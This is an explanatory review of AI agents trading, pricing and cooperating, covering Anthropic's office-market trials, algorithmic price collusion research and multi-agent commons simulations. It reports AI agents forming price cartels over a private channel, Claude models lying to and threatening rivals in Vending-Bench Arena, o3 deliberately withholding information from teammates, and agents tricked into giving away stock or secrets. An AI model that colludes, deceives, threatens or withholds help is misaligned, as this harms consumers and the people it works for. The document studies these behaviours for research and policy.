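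The price gap was much larger in some individual sales. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35. Opus asked $60 for the same ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65.

Getting $27 more from the same buyer for the same bike created no value for the group. Finding several bidders for the ruby may have created some, if it went to a person who wanted it more. The $2.68 estimate mixes the two effects, because models were assigned at random but trading partners were not. Anthropic acknowledges that the price figures may overstate the model's effect if Opus agents found better opportunities.

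Simple averages exaggerate how much the buyer's model affected the price. Opus agents sold at an average price of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect that Anthropic estimated, because the two averages cover different goods.

### Getting a worse deal without noticing

Participants saw and rated their results from all four markets before learning which one was real. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might lose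 out in real markets without realising it.

The ranking alone is weak evidence for this. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about one time in three. But with only 28 people, a real preference could easily have gone undetected. The result would have passed the usual statistical test only if at least 20 of them had chosen the same model. Even if 61% of all users preferred their Opus results, 20 or more people in a group of 28 would do so only about one time in six.

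The fairness ratings are more convincing. A loss could go unnoticed because both $38 and $65 may seem reasonable for a broken bike, and a seller who gets $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65. Participants saw four versions of their own results, but an ordinary user sees only one.

People may also have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. Someone who wanted a snowboard would probably prefer the market where they got one, even if their agent overpaid by $2.45. If so, Haiku's users still lost money, but money was a poor measure of how well their agents served them.

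If users can't tell a weak agent from a strong one, they have little reason to switch, and word of mouth won't help them. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for benchmarks that compare agents, and worries that developers will train their agents to do well on the benchmarks and not much else.

### Tough instructions

Some participants asked their agents to be kind to colleagues, and others told them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The tough instructions made little difference. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had asked for about $26 more. After allowing for this, Anthropic found a gain of only about $1, which could be due to chance. Agents told to buy aggressively paid 56 cents more on average, which could also be due to chance.

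The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout its negotiation for a folding bike. But an instruction to haggle hard doesn't prevent an agent from accepting less. According to the theory of commitment, the other side has a reason to yield only if the agent's limit is binding and known, and these agents' limits were private.

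The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because participants chose their own instructions and may have differed in other ways. Claude also judged which instructions were aggressive from the interviews. A fairer test would give the same person's agent an aggressive instruction in one market and a friendly one in another.

### Swapping books

Anthropic's second trial, Project Swap, published in September 2026, came closer to that test. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. They talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then pitched books to one another and arranged swaps. The aim was for each person to get a book they would enjoy reading over the summer.

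Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the one the participant's agent would have given. Agents and participants preferred the same book in 61% of all possible pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to perfect agreement.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. For example, if one participant brings a thriller and another brings a history of Rome, and each agent thinks its user would prefer the other book, the agents will agree to swap at once. If each agent is right 61% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, 37% of such swaps leave both participants better off, 15% leave both worse off, and 48% leave one better off and the other worse off. More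 bargaining skill cannot improve those odds, because the agents already agree.

In the office market, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had guessed his taste correctly, but it did not know he owned that snowboard because this had not come up in the interview.

Part of this problem will shrink as models improve. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between what a user never manages to say and what the agent misunderstands. Better models misunderstand less, so more of the remaining gap comes from what users leave out. The size of that gap depends on the task. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout. Readers choosing a novel are more like the buyer. This difference between tasks may also be why bargaining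 skill stood out more in Project Deal, where every seller wanted money and an agent could pursue that without knowing much about its user.

In some areas, an agent can learn much of what a person wants from a short description. Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowdworkers described the kinds of paid online tasks they liked. Using these descriptions, a language model ranked a large number of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller number. One worker's description ruled out tasks that took more than 30 minutes or paid less than $10 an hour. Rules like these settle many choices between tasks, but few readers could write such rules for choosing books.

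A longer interview would presumably help, but it would use up the time the agent is supposed to save. If a user has to spend half an hour explaining their taste to get a better second-hand book, that work just replaces the work of haggling. The interview makes more sense if the agent remembers the answers and uses them for years.

When Anthropic re-ran the book markets in simulation, the model again mattered more than the instructions. This is better evidence than the office market, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves, while people in the office market chose their own. The re-runs can't show how people would have felt about the swaps, since nobody actually exchanged books.

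### Friendly markets and hostile ones

The participants in both trials were colleagues who had volunteered and would see each other again. One participant in the office market told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a bad deal cost little. People selling to strangers, or selling something worth a month's wages, might give their agents different instructions and check the results more carefully.

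The agents were also all versions of Claude. When an employee let her agent buy a gift for itself, it offered $3 for the ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". It is unclear whether agents from the same company go easier on each other, but a market with several companies' models could turn out differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) cites Project Deal as a beginning, but says that much remains uncertain about such dealings at scale and warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might add up to bad results for everyone.

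Participants also had little reason to cheat. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and expects that companies trading for profit may learn to design offers that catch agents' attention, or to trick agents into revealing secrets. One entrant's agent in the MIT negotiation competition had already tricked agents into revealing secrets.

Agents did badly when dealing with mischievous people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop that lost money over time while a version of Claude ran it. Employees goaded the agent into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The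 employees and journalists were partly doing it for fun, so these cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would try. They do show that an agent can trade sensibly with polite people and still be easy to exploit.

### Buying from suppliers

Procurement involves large sums and commercial pressure, which the office trials lacked. PYMNTS reports that rules for what the agents may do still lag behind their use. Contracts like Walmart's show that companies trust agents with binding decisions, but they don't show that the agents bargain better than people or that suppliers benefit.

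Some of the public evidence comes from people who sell software, such as Keil of Lio. Sellers are well placed to know how much authority customers give agents, but they also have a reason to describe their most enthusiastic customers. The amount of money an agent controls also doesn't measure how much it saves.

Even an accurate figure for savings would not reveal whether suppliers gained or lost. Suppose an agent gets a $700 discount on a supplier's $100,000 bill. The buyer's accounts would show the same 0.7% discount however the agent got it. If the agent only pressed harder, the buyer gained $700 and the supplier lost $700. But the agent may have offered to pay a month early in return. If early payment costs the buyer $400 in lost interest and saves the supplier $1,000 on a loan, each is $300 better off.

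Cheap negotiation could create the most value in the second kind of deal, since a small supplier may never before have had the chance to discuss its terms. A company with thousands of suppliers could find out how often this happens by randomly assigning suppliers to an agent or to its usual staff. It could then compare the results on both sides, including how many suppliers refused to sign.

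## Pricing and trading software in real markets, and its simulations

Petrol stations display their prices publicly, whereas supply contracts are private. Germany also publishes the prices of every station. Pricing software is the longest-running case of programs acting for rival firms, and records like these make it the best documented.

### German petrol stations

The software that German petrol stations began to adopt in 2017 learns from their own sales, but no public record shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from the stations' prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly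 it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not could mislead, because a well-run station may both buy new software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Head offices sometimes help pay for new technology, and their decisions are unlikely to depend on one station's manager or on roadworks outside it. The researchers estimated that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15%.

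Higher margins could come from weaker competition, or from software that forecasts demand better or detects changes in wholesale prices sooner. Better forecasting or faster detection would also raise margins at stations with no local competitor, but Assad and colleagues found no increase there. They also found that in markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some stations adopted the software, but rose by almost 40% when all of them did, compared with markets where none had.

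In markets with two stations, margins rose only where both used pricing programs. If the programs were simply better at pricing, margins should also have risen where a program competed against a person. The cause is probably the way the programs react to each other.

The 28% increase that Hammond and colleagues cited is close to the result in an early draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), which used a slightly different test for adoption. In that draft, the increase for two adopters was 3.4 cents a litre, or €1.70 on a 50-litre tank. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. An agreement between owners could have raised prices at once, so the delay suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high.

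The stations' later behaviour fits this explanation. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, while its response to price rises did not change. A station gains little by cutting its price if its rival will match the cut within minutes. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishments that hold a cartel together, but it could also come from a simple rule to match any lower price.

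### Landlords who share software

The petrol data don't show whether rival stations bought the same product. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which pricing software American landlords bought. They matched this with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Two products, YieldStar and LRO, dominated the market until RealPage, which owned YieldStar, bought LRO in December 2017. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in the data used pricing software.

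The software could help each landlord react faster to the market, or it could recommend the rents that maximise the landlords' combined profit. In a recession, these would have opposite effects. From 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and filled more of their apartments, which is consistent with landlords reacting faster. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and left more apartments empty. Either explanation would fit this pattern, so data from the recovery alone cannot distinguish between them.

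Calder-Wang and Kim also found that where more landlords in a neighbourhood used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The share of landlords using the other product made no clear difference. Faster reactions alone would not explain the higher rents and lower occupancy, because they would move both in the same direction. However, a local rise in costs could also push rents up and occupancy down.

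To deal with this problem, they estimated how readily tenants in ten cities switch between buildings. They used these estimates and the actual rents to calculate what each landlord's costs must have been if it maximised only its own profit, or if it maximised the combined profit of everyone using its software. Under the correct assumption, unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to certain other features of the market. Before the merger, the test favoured the assumption that users of the same product maximised their combined profit, but it showed no sign of coordination between users of different products. After the merger, the test was inconclusive about whether the two groups coordinated with each other, perhaps because RealPage had not yet combined the systems.

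They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment. For 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives about $1.5 billion. This figure covers only the harm from coordination, and tenants may also pay less in a downturn because of the software. The White House report *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates only the harm from coordination, and notes that more responsive prices could make a competitive market more efficient.

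Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose argument appears in PYMNTS, think the effect is so small because buildings are full. A landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to a neighbour with no empty apartments, so coordinating with that neighbour adds little. If so, the same software could do more harm in a market with spare capacity.

Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" only to describe the level of rents, and say they cannot explain how it came about. Software that pools landlords' data might change rents just by giving each landlord better information. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a test to distinguish this effect from collusion in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026). They work out which costs could explain the rents under any possible sharing of information, so that only rents that information sharing cannot explain would point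 to collusion.

### Higher prices without collusion

Programs can also raise prices without sharing data or punishing anyone, if one is faster than the other. In the earlier example of price competition, each firm sells 40 units if both sell at cost, and it loses 3 sales, 2 of them to its rival, for every dollar it adds to its price.

Now suppose that firm 1 changes its price once a week and firm 2's software can respond within minutes. If firm 1 charges *p₁* above cost, firm 2's most profitable response is

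*p₂* = (40 + 2*p₁*) / 6

Firm 1 has less reason to cut its price because it knows firm 2 will immediately cut its own. Firm 1's best price rises from $10 to $11.43 above cost, and firm 2 responds with $10.48. Firm 2 can earn even more if its software always undercuts firm 1 by $3. Firm 1 then sells 40 − 3*p₁* + 2(*p₁* − 3) units, or 34 − *p₁*, and does best by charging $17 above cost.

| | Firm 1's price above cost | Firm 2's price above cost | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
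|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both set prices at the same time** | $10.00 | $10.00 | $300 | $300 |
| **Firm 2 responds as profitably as it can** | $11.43 | $10.48 | $305 | $329 |
| **Firm 2 always undercuts by $3** | $17.00 | $14.00 | $289 | $448 |
| **Perfect collusion** | $20.00 | $20.00 | $400 | $400 |

Both firms charge much more than they would without firm 2's rule of always undercutting its rival, though customers might think firm 2 is competing hard. The rule raises prices because firm 2 is committed to it. Once firm 1 charges $17, firm 2 could earn about $456 by dropping to $12.33, but if firm 1 expected that, it would not charge $17. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a fast firm can push prices up in this way even when its rival thinks only about current profit. As in the table, the fast firm can earn more than it would from full collusion.

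*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) found that, of the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines, two could change their prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so early every Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily seller charged about 10% more than the fastest seller, and the weekly sellers about 30% more. The fast sellers also reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices.

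These patterns fit the theory, but they don't prove that speed caused the gaps. With only five sellers, other differences could explain them, such as the slower sellers having more loyal customers. Brown and MacKay therefore built a model of the market from its prices and sales. They calculated that average prices were 5% higher than if all five sellers had set prices at the same time, and that this raised profits by 10% and reduced consumers' gains from buying by 4%.

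In the same model, if every firm has a fast program, simple rules that tie each firm's price to its rival's can keep prices as high as a cartel would. Brown and MacKay note that such rules on both sides, instead of collusion, could explain the increase in German markets with two petrol stations.

### How programs can learn to punish a price cut

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulations that programs can learn to do this even when they cannot communicate and have no instructions to cooperate. The programs used Q-learning, an old and simple method of learning by trial and error.

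In the basic version, two firms each chose from 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. That gives 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price it might choose, a program keeps an estimate of its present and future profit, for a total of 3,375 estimates. After every period, it updates the one it has just tried:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

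Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight given to the future. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the program earns 8, and its highest estimate for the next situation is 60. With *α* at 0.15 and *δ* at 0.95, the new estimate is 52.25. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate. It also tries prices at random, often at first and less over time.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of settings, the programs reached 70–90%. In the two-firm example above, where each firm earns $300 under competition and $400 under perfect collusion, 85% would mean $385 each.

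The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, usually by a similar amount whether the original cut was large or small. Both then gradually returned to high prices, mostly within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had been forced to cut its price earned less over time than it would have without the cut.

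Programs set prices close to competitive levels when they had no memory, and so could not punish anyone, or when they gave little weight to the future. The high prices in other versions were therefore unlikely to come from a simple failure to learn. With three firms, the programs still reached 64% of the possible gain, and with four they reached 56%. In early laboratory experiments, groups of four or more people almost never colluded without talking, though some later experiments found more collusion.

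### Is it too slow, and does it depend on the settings?

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to stabilize, averaging about 850,000 at typical settings, or roughly eight years if a period lasts five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the delay. A program cannot learn to collude while its rival picks prices at random, because such a rival does not punish price cuts.

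Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulations before using them. To test the second point, they paired trained programs with new partners. The programs at first kept only about 20% of the possible gain, but recovered most of the rest in less than a tenth of the original training time. Other methods could also learn faster than Q-learning, which treats prices of $1.50 and $1.51 as unrelated and so can't apply what it learns about one to the other. In the German data, margins rose after about a year, which is slow but much shorter than the time a petrol station stays in business.

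The software's design also affects how fast it learns to collude and whether it colludes at all. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes one experiment in which a newer neural-network method learned to collude faster than Q-learning, and another in which it did not collude at all. When the newer method faced an ordinary Q-learner, it exploited its rival instead of colluding. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* notes that collusion disappears in some simulations if the programs simply take into account that lower prices bring more sales.

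Asker, Fershtman and Pakes made the related criticism that the results depend heavily on how programs learn from each period. In the usual Q-learning simulation, a program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. If it also works out what it would have earned at other prices, competition can return. Their simulations raised the possibility that high prices come from poor learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue in their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, that the difference lies in how the programs explore, and that programs that update one price at a time but try prices at random do learn real punishments.

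Other researchers think that some high prices in simulations come from too little exploration. According to Hadfield and Koh, programs may discard good strategies too early and get stuck in weak competition. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) finds that programs without memory should eventually reach competitive prices if they keep exploring. But when the programs give a lot of weight to future profits, this can take so long that customers would, in practice, pay high prices.

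A firm can also choose its program's settings. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) models two firms that choose how much their programs explore. There is no collusion if one program never explores and the other does, or if both explore too much. But firms that foresee the long-run results choose settings that produce some collusion, though less than in simulations where the researcher chooses the settings. This partly answers the objection about settings, because firms have a reason to look for ones that produce collusion. However, the model assumes that firms can predict the results, which is hard when they know little about a competitor's software.

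Whether such collusion threatens real customers is still disputed. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out that most simulations phase out the programs' experimentation and then check whether prices are high. A program in a changing market would keep experimenting, so prices would never settle permanently. The harm then depends on how well a pattern of high prices survives constant small disturbances.

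### Language models that set prices

Language models are trained on text about price wars, so they don't need 850,000 periods to learn that price wars are expensive. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each copy saw recent prices and profits and wrote notes for itself to use in the next round. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level, although the researchers had only told each copy to pursue its own firm's long-run profit.

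Small differences in wording in the instructions changed how high prices went. Prices were lower when the prompt added that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. With the wording that led to higher prices, the models' notes showed more concern about starting a price war. A firm could end up with a more collusive agent because of a sentence that nobody wrote for that purpose. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models have behaved in similar ways.

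In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

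The explicit agreement is much clearer evidence of collusion than the matching prices. Firms with identical costs and products would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so the evidence from matching depends on how far those prices are above cost. Anthropic counts the matching as collusion but does not give the price levels. It thinks similar agents make similar choices, which can remove the usual pressure to compete. A market with models from several developers might therefore behave differently.

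Training may also affect whether agents form cartels. The Claude models that lied and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena also formed illegal cartels, according to Anderson. The cartels also disappeared when Anthropic left out the training it blamed, which covered business tasks and resisting hostile agents. This suggests that language models can run businesses without forming cartels. But Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, so the comparison does not show which one was responsible, and the models may also have differed in other ways.

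Removing the training could make agents easier to manipulate. Earlier agents gave secrets to competitors and a shop's entire stock to journalists, so developers have good reasons to teach agents to resist manipulation. They would need to do this without also teaching agents to treat a cartel as a sensible business strategy.

### When fast rules feed on each other

Programs that react to one another can also produce prices that benefit nobody. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon booksellers whose programs priced a book about flies based on each other's prices. One seller charged 0.9983 times its competitor's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually reached nearly $24 million. Each rule made some sense on its own, and either seller would have stopped the increases if they had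 been watching.

In financial markets, such a process can do much more damage before anyone steps in. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The report by the American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced this "flash crash" to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

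High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The contracts' price stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

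Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Rules that worked on an ordinary day could apparently help cause a crash when one large seller ignored the price. That seller may not have been the only cause. American prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed large sell orders that day without meaning to carry them out, and he pleaded guilty. The crash is good evidence that fast programs can amplify a shock, but it involved no collusion. The five-second pause shows that a simple market-wide rule can help.

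### Agreement, shared software and independent adaptation

When several firms charge high prices, their owners may have agreed to do so and used software to carry out the agreement. The firms may instead have bought the same software, whose supplier coordinates their prices without any direct contact between them. Or each firm may have its own program, and the programs may have adapted to each other. Customers pay too much in all three cases, but the law treats the cases very differently, and prices alone are often not enough to tell which one occurred.

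The German data are good evidence that the effect on margins comes from competition between programs, and the delay of about a year fits adaptation better than a new agreement. But nobody outside the industry knows which stations use the same supplier, so Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software. The rental data point to shared software, because the pattern appeared among users of one product and not between users of different products. But the data cannot show whether the landlords knowingly agreed to anything, which usually takes emails, contracts or witnesses to establish.

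In most countries, competition law forbids agreements between competitors but allows a firm to raise its price because it expects others to follow. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most places, even if the software later learns to keep prices high. Using software to carry out an explicit cartel agreement is already illegal.

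American courts have disagreed about how to treat competitors that share pricing software. In 2022, tenants began suing RealPage, which makes rent-pricing software, and the landlords who used it. Courts can treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, or they can weigh its harm against its benefits, which makes a case much harder for plaintiffs to win. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court in the RealPage case chose to weigh harm against benefits because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, did not leave every decision to the software and had no way to enforce the prices. In a similar case against another software company, Yardi, a court in Seattle treated the alleged scheme as illegal in itself.

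The US Justice Department also sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage's software may not use competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and may train on their confidential data only when it is at least a year old. The settlement did not decide whether RealPage had broken the law. Calder-Wang and Kim note that cases by several states and the litigation against Yardi were still under way in February 2026.

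Hotel guests in Las Vegas had less success when they accused several hotels of using the same pricing software to keep room rates high. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that buying the same software as competitors is not by itself an illegal restraint on competition. In October 2025, California and New York adopted laws on shared pricing software. New York's applies to landlords, while California's covers business more generally, but only where the software is part of an agreement or someone pressures a firm into following the prices it recommends.

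MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that a single firm with better software than its rivals, such as a faster program, can raise prices across a competitive market without any collusion. Cartel law does not prohibit this. Brookings suggests limiting how often firms may change their prices, or stopping their programs from using competitors' prices. Limiting price changes would make it harder for firms to respond to sudden changes in demand, and a ban on using competitors' prices would require regulators to see how the software works.

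Regulators may find it easier to inspect a pricing program than a sales manager's intentions. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities who suspect collusion should obtain the pricing software and run it in a simulated copy of the market. If it punishes every price cut and then returns to a high price, they have a kind of evidence they could never get from people. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that if collusion by software becomes common, firms should have to prove that their programs did not contribute to an offence, and outside suppliers should be held responsible for their part in it.

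To test a language-model agent, the authority would need a copy of the model, the firm's actual instructions and the agent's notes from earlier rounds. The instructions matter because a sentence in them can change the prices the agent sets. Where agents negotiate a cartel in plain language, as they did over Anthropic's private channel, the messages themselves could be the evidence, if the firm has kept them.

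## Simulated commons, coordination problems and clashing tasks

When rival shops' agents refrain from undercutting one another, customers pay more, but when agents fishing a shared lake limit their catch, the fish stock lasts for everyone. Researchers have built simulations to study whether agents hold back when that helps the whole group, whether they can coordinate when they share a goal, and what they do when their instructions conflict.

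### A lake with five boats

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they all see and discuss the catches. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses and nobody can fish again. A group succeeds if its stock lasts 12 months.

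Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. Taking only slightly more soon exhausts the stock. If each catches 12 tons, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40, and the agents take all 40 in the third month.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made its resource last the full year in 53% of runs, including runs of two similar games about a pasture and a polluted river. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%. Most smaller models used up the resource in the first month.

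Greed doesn't fully explain these collapses. When models chose a catch without any discussion, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and the models that did so more often also kept their resources going longer. Even the better models overused the resource by about 22% more when they couldn't discuss it.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average. The researchers based the sentence on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But it also included the safe catch, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate that amount themselves.

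Results still vary widely among newer models. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a harder version of the fishing game five times with each of eight recent models. In this version, agents also starved if their catch and savings fell below 7 tons in a round. A full lake could feed all five agents, who together needed 35 tons a round and could safely take 50. At least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 29 of the 40 runs, and nobody starved in 21 of those.

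With GPT-5.4 Mini, every agent survived every run. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents emptied the lake in all five runs, after fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's agents never took too much as a group, but in every run some of them caught too little and starved. The starvation rule makes these results hard to compare with those from 2024.

### Does greater capability bring more cooperation?

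Better reasoning should help agents manage a lake, which is partly a problem of arithmetic, but it may also show them that they can gain by cheating. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60%, and its members split it equally. If all seven gave everything, each would get back 32 tokens. But an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it gave, so it could earn more by giving nothing. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

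Meta's Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people gave in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 5.4. It gave 5 or fewer 69% of the time, which none of the four models without extended reasoning did. Explaining one choice, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, although the researchers had not told it to do that.

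Some reasoning models behaved better. At its medium setting, o3-mini gave about 11 tokens and never free-rode. Two of the five reasoning versions had only one run each because more runs would have cost too much.

Later evidence suggests that reasoning does not explain why some models are selfish and others cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, each played once. The five newer models almost never cooperated, whether or not they reasoned at length, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. However, the researchers had instructed every model to maximise its own points, which in a one-off dilemma means not cooperating. The result is therefore weak evidence of how these models would act for a user who cared about other people.

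*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents with no conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required information held by other copies. Sending information was free, and the agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Simple software completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for information, answering requests and submitting finished tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of that total and o3-mini 50%, but the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. General capability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, though that is too few to rule out a link.

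Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from lack of skill. o3 reached 95% of the best possible score when software answered every request, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. This suggests that o3 could do the work but withheld information. Some models' private notes also contained explicit decisions to withhold it.

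The test measures willingness imperfectly. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Part of that drop may come from how the models handled so many automatic requests. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had been withholding information, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the scores of those that lacked skill.

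Other tests suggest that newer models coordinate better. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. The Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes, and they abandoned most of their changes. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, but mainly by not editing one another's files. Only the agents using the newer Sonnet 5 both shared files and got their changes accepted, though all the models produced bad games.

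In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents made a choice such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among the agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the hard part was sharing information and getting others to take it seriously.

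The newest models did best in these last two tests, where all the agents wanted the same result. But in a social dilemma, a more capable agent may be quicker to see that it can gain by not cooperating. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat others.

### Unfamiliar partners

Cooperating with a stranger also requires the ability to work out what kind of partner they are. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams designed agents for unfamiliar partners and situations. In the simulations, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers considered a strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played social dilemmas.

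Each agent took part in two ways. As a "resident", it was in a group made up mostly of its own copies, to test whether cooperation would survive contact with a few outsiders who did not cooperate. As a "visitor", it joined a group made up mostly of others and had to pick up their customs.

Agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than a simple agent the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

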